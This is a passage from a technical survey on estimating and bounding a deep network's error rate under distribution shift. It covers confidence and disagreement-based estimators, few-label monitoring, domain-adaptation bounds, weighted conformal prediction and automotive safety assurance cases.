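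An estimator can also depend less on confidence by using the proportions of the classes in the training data as a reference. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares one such estimator, POT, with average confidence. Average confidence became less accurate as the mix of predicted classes moved away from its usual proportions. POT did not show this pattern, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. However, its reference is only right if the true mix of classes stays close to that in training.

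### Disagreement between models

As with an ensemble, disagreement between two separately trained networks suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. One baseline that Garg and colleagues tested estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree.

This works only if the networks' mistakes overlap to the right degree. Suppose there are two classes and each network is wrong on 23% of the foggy pictures. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 35% of the pictures, so the estimate is too high. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the estimate is zero. Two networks trained only on sunny roads could well share mistakes.

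A more demanding version searches for a model that still does well on the training distribution but disagrees with the network on as many of the new inputs as possible. If even this model mostly agrees with the network, the training data rule out most other answers. If it often disagrees, the training data allow other answers, although the network's may still be correct. Detectron (2023) runs this search by retraining models for every new batch, so it needs the training data during operation. A related method uses the search to calculate an upper bound on the error rate, under its own assumptions.

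### Detecting failures from disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the retraining with random sampling. Its method, D3M, raises an alarm when it detects signs that the error rate has risen, but it does not estimate the rate.

1. Train the network with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over the logits for each input instead of one fixed set.
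2. Draw a random batch of inliers kept out of training. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the network's own predictions.
3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 batches to learn how large this maximum usually is.
4. In operation, calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in 90% of the inlier batches.

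The group tested D3M on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy: from some hospitals to others in a heart disease dataset, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (a later collection made to resemble it), and to a new hospital in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images used to detect cancer. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, by the number of inputs in the batch.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
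|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

D3M almost never missed a drop in accuracy when it had 200 inputs, but its results were erratic with small batches. On the heart disease data with 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs. Detectron did better on that test, with a detection rate of 82%, and also on CIFAR-10.1, with 83%.

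Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift, using the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a network on earlier admissions to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed. D3M, set to a false-alarm level of 5%, raised few alarms and fewer than the methods it was compared with. When they instead trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

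The detection rates are probably optimistic. For each batch size, the group chose the settings that gave few false alarms on inliers and the highest detection rate on the test shift, so they tuned the method on the same shift they used to test it. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on fresh inliers. An engineer could apply this filter too, because it needs only inliers, but could not tune on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

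The theory also does not show that D3M's alarms indicate extra errors. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised D3M seldom raises an alarm unless disagreement has increased. To conclude that errors have increased too, they require disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, plus a margin. They measure that size by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than this distance, and no real shift can meet the condition. The evidence that the alarms indicate extra errors therefore comes from the experiments.

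Larger batches don't always help, either. If the alternative models can disagree with the network as much on inliers as on the new inputs, D3M detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms. The group recommends a more accurate network, which leaves less room for disagreement on inliers.

### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Detecting that the inputs have changed is easier than estimating the error rate. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) choose several confidence thresholds on inliers and calculate a lower limit on the share of inputs that should pass each one. If too few of the most recent inputs pass, the method raises an alarm. It is much faster than the usual statistical tests because it does not go back to the original data for each check. In the fog example, it would probably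 raise an alarm when 230 pictures instead of 80 fell below the threshold, even if the network had classified all 230 correctly.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to make alarms correspond more closely to harm. They worked with tabular foundation models, which receive a table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their method, CALD, keeps a small set of labelled inliers as an anchor. For each new batch, it briefly retrains the last part of the model to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting its own original predictions on the batch.

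If the batch resembles the anchor, these aims conflict, and the model's loss on the anchor stays high. The loss falls if the batch differs from the anchor, because the model can then change its answers on the batch without spoiling those on the anchor. CALD first runs the procedure on 50 batches of inliers, then raises an alarm when a new batch gives a lower anchor loss than 95% of those batches did.

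The group tested CALD with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 shifts. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. The averages below come from their results for each shift.

| Method | Alarms on 7 harmful shifts | No alarm on 7 harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Softmax | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (uses gradients) | 76% | 64% |
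| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| MMD (tests for any change) | 94% | 17% |

Nearest neighbours and MMD detected most harmful shifts largely because they raised alarms for nearly everything. CALD with TabICL best balanced detecting harmful shifts against ignoring harmless ones, but plain softmax was equally good on the harmful shifts and nearly as good on the harmless ones. With TabPFN, CALD was no better than GradOrth. Whether some alarms count as false also depends on how large a drop in accuracy the group chose to call harmful. CALD raised an alarm almost every time on a bank marketing dataset, where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under that threshold.

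When conditions have not changed, the probability that CALD raises a false alarm on a batch has a proven limit, about 7% in these experiments. The proof does not cover the results in the table, because the group chose the learning rate for each dataset partly by looking at shifted data. With one learning rate fixed in advance, the average AUROC was 0.005 lower, and the false-alarm rate without a shift averaged between 6% and 7%.

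To reduce false alarms on harmless shifts, Nguyen and colleagues added a second signal, the drop in confidence:

drop = average probability of the correct class on labelled inliers − average top probability on the new batch

If these averages are 0.91 and 0.78, the drop is 0.13. The combined test raises an alarm only if the anchor loss indicates a change in the inputs *and* the drop exceeds its own threshold. With TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, this increased the share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while missing few additional harmful ones. It removed the false alarms for credit defaults, hospital readmissions of diabetic patients, and portraits of celebrities. The false alarm for bank marketing remained, because confidence fell sharply there although accuracy fell only slightly.

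The second signal can only cancel alarms, and it brings back the weakness of average confidence. If a shift makes the model confidently wrong, the drop in confidence stays small and the combined test raises no alarm, even though CALD's anchor loss alone might have caught the shift.

### Recreating the shift on labelled data

An engineer who knows what has changed can apply the same change to old labelled data and count the errors directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires knowing where the change came from. Its example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If the data show less listening than usual, customers may really be listening less, or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced some figures with zeros. More customers are likely to cancel only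 in the first case.

Two standard methods each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures, and one in ten labelled pictures was taken at night, so its overall error rate is 6.5%. If half of the new pictures were taken at night, weighting the labelled pictures to match gives an estimate of 12.5%. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded values have changed. It pairs each new row of data with a similar labelled row and gives the new row the same label.

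Leest and colleagues tested both methods when the cause was known. The table shows the average absolute error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The first column of results shows the error from assuming that performance has not changed.

| True cause | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
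| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated the error rate almost exactly when its assumption was right, but each method did worse than assuming no change whenever its assumption was wrong or only partly right.

Their own approach uses data pipeline records to identify which faults occurred. It copies those faults into the labelled data and separately reweights the data to match the current population. It can also estimate how much repairing each fault would help by leaving out one fault at a time. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, treating faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates of both the error rate and the benefit of repairs.

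Similarly, a dirty lens changes how a camera records a scene, while more night driving changes the scenes themselves. Henriksson's group came close to such a test in 2019 when it used simulated fog. Any labels for the original pictures would still have been valid for the foggy versions, and checking a classifier's answers against them would have produced an error estimate for fog. That estimate would be only as good as the simulation, and the engineer would first have to know that the problem was fog.

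### Monitoring with a few labels

Labelling even a small part of the new data removes much of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which come from another model. The true labels correct the bias of the synthetic ones. In its basic form, the estimate is:

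error rate = synthetic error rate on unlabelled inputs + (true error rate − synthetic error rate) on labelled inputs

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 unlabelled foggy pictures and pays someone to label 50 more. The network's predictions differ from the synthetic labels on 15% of the unlabelled pictures. On the 50 labelled pictures, the network makes 12 errors (24%). Its predictions differ from the synthetic labels on 8 of those 12 pictures (16% of the 50) and on none of the other 38. The estimated error rate is 15% + (24% − 16%) = 23%.

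The standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 50 true labels alone. The engineer would need about 114 true labels to reach 4 points without the synthetic ones. Poor synthetic labels reduce the standard error less, but the estimate remains unbiased. An adjustable weight lets the method rely less on synthetic labels that don't help.

The method then calculates an upper limit on the error rate under normal conditions and a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment began. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The engineer sets the probability of any false alarm over the whole period of use, for instance 10%.

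This guarantee holds for any kind of shift and any quality of synthetic labels, but it requires true labels for a random sample of inputs in every round of monitoring. One label per round is enough for the guarantee to hold, but with so few labels the limits are wide and an alarm takes longer. Zhang and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that use no labels, which also offer guarantees but must assume that the network's confidence is reliable.

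D3M's 10% false-alarm level, by contrast, applies to each batch. If results are independent across batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 ordinary batches is about 88%. An engineer could set a stricter level, but would then miss harmful shifts more often.

The few-label method can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate, because it monitors the average since deployment. Suppose the network has an error rate of 8% for 90 rounds, and then fog raises it to 23%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average does not pass 13% until the 46th foggy round, even if the engineer knows every error rate exactly. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit this delay.

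### What the methods need after deployment

All of the methods need a batch of new inputs. They differ most in what else an engineer must supply while the network is in use.

| Method | Result | Also needed in operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | Error rate | One stored threshold | Confident errors |
| Two networks compared | Error rate | A second network | Shared errors |
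| Window-based detection | Alarm | Stored thresholds and limits | Harmless changes |
| D3M | Alarm | Stored disagreement rates | Small batches |
| CALD | Alarm | Labelled inliers and brief retraining | Harmless changes |
| Counterfactual testing | Performance estimate | Labelled old data and records of faults | Changes nobody recorded |
| Few-label monitoring | Alarm | New true labels in every round | Sudden changes after a long good period |

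Average thresholded confidence would be the easiest to run in a car, since it only has to count the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold. Few-label monitoring suits a carmaker that collects pictures from its fleet and can have some labelled, but the result comes too late for the drive on which the pictures were taken.

For safety, it matters most how often an estimate is too low, but there is little published evidence on this. Garg and colleagues, Leest and colleagues and the radar study all report absolute errors. If the true error rate is 23%, estimates of 13% and 33% have the same absolute error, although only the lower one makes the car seem safer than it is. Garg and colleagues describe an artificial case in which their method overestimates accuracy, but the averages for real datasets do not show how often this happens.

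The alarms provide some indirect evidence, because an engineer whose alarm misses a harmful shift will still assume the old, lower error rate. D3M missed 31% of the heart disease batches of 50 inputs and 1% of those of 200. CALD missed 29% of the heart disease batches with either model. With TabPFN, it also missed 81% of the batches from the new hospital in Camelyon17, where accuracy had fallen by about 9 points.

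An engineer could add a safety margin to every estimate. Ten points would have been enough for most of the radar scenarios, but not for the invented fog with extra confident errors, where the estimate was 14 points too low. The engineer could not have learned from the unlabelled pictures that a larger margin was needed.

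## Can errors in new conditions be bounded with a guarantee?

An upper bound on a network's errors cannot be both useful and safe in every case if it is calculated from unlabelled pictures. If a two-class network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 new pictures, reversing every correct label would make it wrong on the other 900 instead. The training set, the network and the pictures would be the same in both cases, so the bound would be too. To be safe in both, it would have to allow at least 900 errors, which is too many to be useful when the network makes only 100.

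Everything a supervisor could read is identical in both worlds, including the pixels, features, logits and disagreements with other networks. Any bound calculated from these values is therefore the same in both worlds, and it must be at least 90% to hold in both. Rejecting doubtful predictions doesn't help. If the supervisor accepts 600 predictions and 30 are wrong in the ordinary world, the other 570 are wrong in the reversed world, so the bound on the error rate among accepted predictions must be at least 95%.

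An engineer who wants a tighter guarantee has to assume that the labels are not reversed in fog, with every lorry labelled a car. Nobody expects such a reversal, but the inputs would be the same with or without it, so only an assumption about the labels can rule it out.

### What an engineer must assume about labels

The usual assumption is covariate shift, meaning that each input keeps its correct label and only the mix of inputs changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption is not enough to guarantee a low error rate on new inputs. In one of its examples, the training inputs are points at odd positions along a line, all labeled 0, and the new inputs are the points at even positions in between. The correct labels for the new points could be all 0 or all 1. Whatever a learner predicts, its error rates in these two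 cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

No point occurs in both sets, so no input can have a different label in each, and covariate shift holds in both worlds. Two sets of photographs also rarely share an image, because a camera almost never records exactly the same pixels twice. The covariate shift assumption is therefore useful only when combined with another, for example that similar pictures have similar labels.

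*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, by Garg's group, introduced average thresholded confidence. It also shows that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in new conditions can be worked out only if the assumptions, the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data together determine how likely each label is for each new input.

An invented example shows how two common assumptions lead to different answers. Cars and lorries are equally common in the training data, and a crude network labels every short-looking vehicle a car and every long-looking one a lorry. In that data, 90% of cars look short, but so do 40% of lorries, perhaps because many were photographed from behind. The network thus mislabels 25% of the training vehicles. Half of the vehicles in the new pictures look long, compared with 35% in the training data.

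- If the only change is that there are more lorries (a label shift), lorries must now make up 80% of the traffic, and the error rate is 34%.
- If a short-looking vehicle is as likely to be a car as before (a covariate shift), the error rate is about 23%.

The unlabelled pictures fit both explanations equally well.

### A bound from the distance between distributions

The classic bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

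error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently a family of classifiers can behave on the old and new inputs. Two classifiers in the family may disagree at different rates on old and new inputs, and ½ d is the largest possible difference between these rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new inputs that any single classifier in the family achieves.

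The proof compares the network with that best joint classifier. On new inputs, the network's error is at most its disagreement with the joint classifier plus the joint classifier's own error. That disagreement is at most ½ d greater than on old inputs, where it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

An engineer can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. (Strictly, the classifier must be one that flags where two members of the family disagree.) If the best classifier misclassifies 30% of the old pictures and 30% of the new ones, ½ d is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the network errs on 8% of old pictures, the bound on its error rate on new ones is 48% plus λ. But sunny and foggy pictures are easy to tell apart. If the classifier makes no mistakes, ½ d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%.

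Measuring λ requires correct labels for the new inputs, which the engineer lacks. Choosing a different family of classifiers doesn't avoid the problem. A very flexible family probably contains a classifier that fits both the old labels and the reversed new ones, so λ is small even in the reversed world, but its divergence d is large. A restricted family has a smaller d, but λ may be large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that both terms have to be small, even under covariate shift.

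The sampling term is also very large in practice. For two-class linear classifiers on 512 features, the published formula puts it at about 400 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled pictures from each set. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 29 million pictures from each set.

### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained much tighter bounds by considering only the network in use instead of every pair of classifiers. They look for the worst plausible set of labels for the new inputs, using disagreement between models much as the label-free alarms do:

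1. Take the trained network's features or logits, without changing the network.
2. Train a critic, which is a linear classifier on those values, to agree with the network on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Repeat this with different starting points and settings.
3. On data kept out of the critic's training, subtract the critic's rate of disagreement on old inputs from its rate on new ones. This difference is the disagreement discrepancy. Keep the critic with the largest one.
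4. Add the discrepancy to the network's error rate on labelled old inputs, along with a margin for sampling error.

The reasoning starts from an exact identity. An error is a disagreement with the correct label, so the error rate on new inputs equals the error rate on old inputs plus the discrepancy between the network and the correct labels. The engineer can't measure that discrepancy and uses the critic's instead. This is safe if the correct labels differ from the network's predictions, by this measure, no more than the critic's do. This condition replaces λ, and if it holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

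error on new inputs ≤ e + D + √((n + 4k) · log(1/δ) / (2nk))

Here e is the error rate on n labelled old inputs, D is the critic's measured discrepancy, and k is the number of new inputs. Suppose the network is wrong on 8% of old pictures, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old pictures and 25% of foggy ones, so D is 22 percentage points. With 1,000 pictures of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin is about 11 points and the bound is 41%. With 10,000 of each, the margin is about 3 points and the bound is 33%.

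Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift, including corruptions, new subtypes of known classes, and data from other sources. The table compares it with label-free estimates. The last column is for networks that had domain-adversarial training, which trains the network to give old and new inputs similar features.

| Method | Error not underestimated | Average absolute error | Error not underestimated, domain-adversarial training |
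|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 points | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 points | 18% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 76% | 8.3 points | 42% |
| Critic on logits | 99% | 15.0 points | 75% |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% |

Even an estimate that is accurate on average can often be too low. Average thresholded confidence had the smallest average absolute error in the table, but it underestimated the error rate in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin to the older estimates, choosing its size on all the datasets but one and testing it on the remaining one. The adjusted estimates fell slightly short of the intended success rate, and on average they were further from the true error than the critic's bound.

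The critic's bound is conservative, particularly when it uses all the features. This is partly because some of the tests had only 68 new inputs, which makes the margin about 18 points even with unlimited old inputs. Domain-adversarial training can instead make the bound too low. If old and new inputs have similar features, no critic can treat them very differently, so the discrepancy stays small whether or not the network's predictions are correct.

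The paper's title includes the word "almost" because the bound depends on a condition. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this condition is equivalent to the bound itself, so an engineer can confirm it only with labels for the new data. In the reversed world, the condition holds only if a linear critic can disagree with the network on about 900 of the 1,000 pictures while still agreeing with it on old ones. If no critic can, the bound is wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that such worlds are unlikely, because nobody chooses the correct labels to make the network fail, and simple functions of the features usually remain accurate after a shift.

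That argument is weaker for novel objects, because the network is wrong about every horse and every fallen ladder, and the critic would have to disagree with it on all of them. The tests used only shifts within known classes.

### Conformal prediction with weights

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. It outputs a set of classes instead of one, and the set contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The engineer takes 1,000 labelled inliers that the network did not train on and scores each one, for example by 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For 90%, the threshold is the 901st lowest score. For a new picture, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

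This works with any network and any score, but the new pictures must come from the same distribution as the 1,000 inliers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends this method to new mixes of inputs. Like importance weighting, it weights each labelled example by how many times more common such an input is in the new conditions than in the old ones (the density ratio).

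Suppose again that one in ten labelled pictures shows night, but half of the new pictures do. Each night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daylight picture gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold is now a weighted quantile, and the night pictures count as much in total as the daylight ones. The effective sample size, by a standard formula, is 360 instead of 1,000, so the result varies more from one sample to another.

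Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The answers were numbers, so they used intervals instead of sets, with a target of containing the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on average. After an artificial shift, this fell to 82.2%, and weighting with the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%.

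The guarantee holds for any network, but it has three requirements. The probability of each label for a given input must stay the same. Every kind of new input must also have been possible in the old conditions (statisticians call this overlapping support). Finally, the engineer must know the density ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that this ratio is high-dimensional. For a camera image, it depends on every pixel.

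The supports must overlap because, if none of the labelled pictures could have shown fog, no weighting of sunny pictures can represent it. When fog is possible but rare among the labelled pictures, a new foggy picture can get a large weight. If that weight is more than a tenth of the total, the set includes every class. When the weights of the 1,000 labelled pictures add up to 1,000, this happens to any new picture whose density ratio is above about 111. The guarantee still holds, but a set that includes every class gives a car no information about what the picture shows.

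A supervisor could use these sets by accepting a prediction only when the set contains a single class. Accepted errors would then make up at most 10% of all inputs, but they could make up a larger share of accepted inputs. If the supervisor accepts half of the inputs, at most 20% of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

#### When the density ratio is an estimate

Engineers often estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, if the classifier gives a picture probability p of being new, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). This is 99 for p = 0.99 and 999 for p = 0.999, so an error of less than one percentage point in p can multiply the weight by ten. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a small classifier error does not limit the error in the weights, and the conformal guarantee weakens most where old data are sparse. *Weight Clipping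 for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes capping the weights and aiming for a slightly higher success rate to compensate.

Even with the true ratio, the 90% success rate is an average over all the sets of labelled pictures the engineer might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the success rate for the one set the engineer has, which may be below 90%. A stricter target can give a guarantee for that set too.

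*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a variant that is closer to what a supervisor needs. It fixes the size of the set and estimates how often the set misses the correct class. For a set containing only the network's top class, this is the error rate. The finite-sample guarantee requires the true density ratio, and the paper gives no limit on how far off the estimate may be when the weights are estimated. On CIFAR-10-C, a collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, average thresholded confidence was more accurate than this variant, although it has no general guarantee under covariate shift.

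### Learners that may refuse

Another approach is to let the learner refuse to give an answer. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, describe learners that receive labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs. The learner either refuses the whole batch or returns a model with this guarantee, which holds with high probability:

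error on new inputs ≤ lowest training error in the family + λ + ε

Again, λ is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on old and new inputs, and ε is a small number that the engineer chooses. The bound has no divergence term because the learner itself tests for harmful differences. It compares how a set of features varies and correlates in the old and new inputs, and refuses if the patterns differ too much.

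In the two-worlds example, such a learner must refuse if its family contains an accurate model for each world, since no single model could be accurate in both. If the family contains no accurate model for the reversed world, the learner may accept, but λ is then large in that world and the guarantee is weak. The engineer can't tell which world applies, so an accepted batch is guaranteed to have low error only if the engineer also assumes that λ is small.

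A learner could meet this guarantee by refusing everything, so the definition also requires it to accept with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. If the distribution changes even slightly, as in light fog, the definition no longer requires the learner to accept, so it may refuse batches that a model would have handled well.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the training inputs either are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition, or very rarely take extreme values. They also assume that the networks have a fixed number of layers and outputs that change only gradually with the input. They assume nothing about the distribution of the new inputs, although the labels must not be too extreme.

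The method is still far from applicable to a camera network in a car. It trains its own model and does not certify an existing network. That model predicts numbers instead of choosing classes, and its error is measured as root-mean-square error. The method is efficient for networks with one hidden layer of a common type, but for a broader class of deep networks, the upper bound on its running time has an exponent that doubles with each added layer.

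### When outlier detection is learnable

A supervisor that rejects every outlier needs no assumptions about the outliers' labels. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a supervisor can learn to do this from inliers alone. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm approaches the performance of the best supervisor in its family as the training set grows, for every allowed combination of inliers and outliers.

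Outlier detection is generally not learnable if inliers and outliers can overlap. Suppose 20% of inliers look exactly like half of the outliers. Rejecting this shared group is better if outliers make up more than about 29% of inputs, and accepting it is better otherwise. The training set contains no outliers, so no amount of training data is enough to estimate their share and determine which choice is better.

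Fang and colleagues found that even without overlap, the problem is learnable for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all those in the previous layer, only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so no training set could cover a meaningful share of them.

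The results are more favourable when there are only a few possible inlier distributions, such as a fixed list of datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each inlier distribution, a single supervisor can be nearly optimal on the inliers and on every kind of outlier that might appear with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that far outliers can be learnable in image tasks, but that no algorithm will work everywhere. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar conclusions for AUROC.

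Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that a lack of overlap between inliers and outliers is not enough to make the problem learnable, even with any type of supervisor and no fixed limit on the amount of training data. But they also proved that it is learnable if every outlier is more than a known distance τ from all possible inliers. Their general procedure accepts an input only if no allowed outlier could occur at that point. With a gap of τ, it accepts the inputs within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour supervisor with k = 1. It never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer inliers as the training set grows.

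This is a real guarantee, but it assumes that a gap separates unseen outliers from inliers. That assumption is plausible for pictures from a completely different source, but it fails in the supervisor's feature space for the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats. Even with a gap, the network would still make its ordinary errors on inliers.

### How missed outliers raise the risk

The effect of missed outliers on the error rate is simple to calculate. Let π be the share of inputs that are outliers, a the share of inliers that the supervisor accepts, r the error rate among those, and m the share of outliers that it misses. If every prediction on an outlier counts as an error, the risk among accepted predictions is:

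risk = ((1 − π) · a · r + π · m) / ((1 − π) · a + π · m)

Suppose 10% of inputs are outliers and the supervisor misses 20% of them. It accepts 95% of inliers, and the network is wrong on 5% of those. Accepted inliers then make up 85.5% of all inputs and missed outliers 2%, so the supervisor accepts 87.5% of inputs in total. Errors on accepted inliers are 4.275% of all inputs, and counting every missed outlier as an error brings the total to 6.275%. Dividing this by 87.5% gives a risk of 7.2% on accepted inputs.

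| Outliers missed | Risk with 10% outliers | Risk with 1% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 14.9% | 6.0% |

To keep the risk below 6% when a tenth of the inputs are outliers, the supervisor could miss only about 9% of them. Engineers can measure a and r on labelled inliers, but they cannot measure m for unforeseen outliers. Without further assumptions, the only safe value for m is 100%, which means counting every outlier as missed.

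### Putting numbers in a safety argument

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) treats unfamiliar inputs this way. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The paper's example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. If the component is used only on these roads, it passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images.

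However, cars may cross into France, and the design of the signs may change. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on every input outside its intended conditions, because nobody can test a representative sample of such inputs. They then add evidence step by step. The table shows how each step changes the highest failure rate allowed in testing (strictly, the upper confidence limit on that rate).

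| Evidence added | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| Tests within the intended conditions only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside those conditions | 0.15% |
| A supervisor catches 30% of failures within them | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of uses outside them | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The calculation includes the error supervisor because engineers can test it on a representative sample of failures within the intended conditions. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 failures, and the lower confidence limit on that share is about 30%. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify such a figure for advanced outlier detectors, because engineers have no representative sample of the inputs these detectors should catch. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using the detectors as a last line of defence, but leave them out of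 the calculation.

The GPS check is different because it responds to one known cause, and its reliability doesn't depend on what the camera sees. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of the uses outside the intended conditions happen abroad and that GPS detects 99% of those, which gives the 49.5%. Simply checking that sensor values lie within set limits can also help detect uses outside the intended conditions. The weak point is the estimate that only 0.05% of uses fall outside those conditions. Kläs and colleagues say that this number usually can't be estimated from statistics alone, so it depends partly on expert judgement, which should be pessimistic.

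The same approach works for the motorway supervisor. If 10% of inputs are outliers and we assume it catches none of them, the risk is at most 14.9%. If half of the outliers occur because the car has left the motorway, and a map check catches 99% of those without rejecting any motorway pictures, the limit falls to 10.3%. If outliers make up 20% of the inputs instead, the limit is 16.1% even with the map check.
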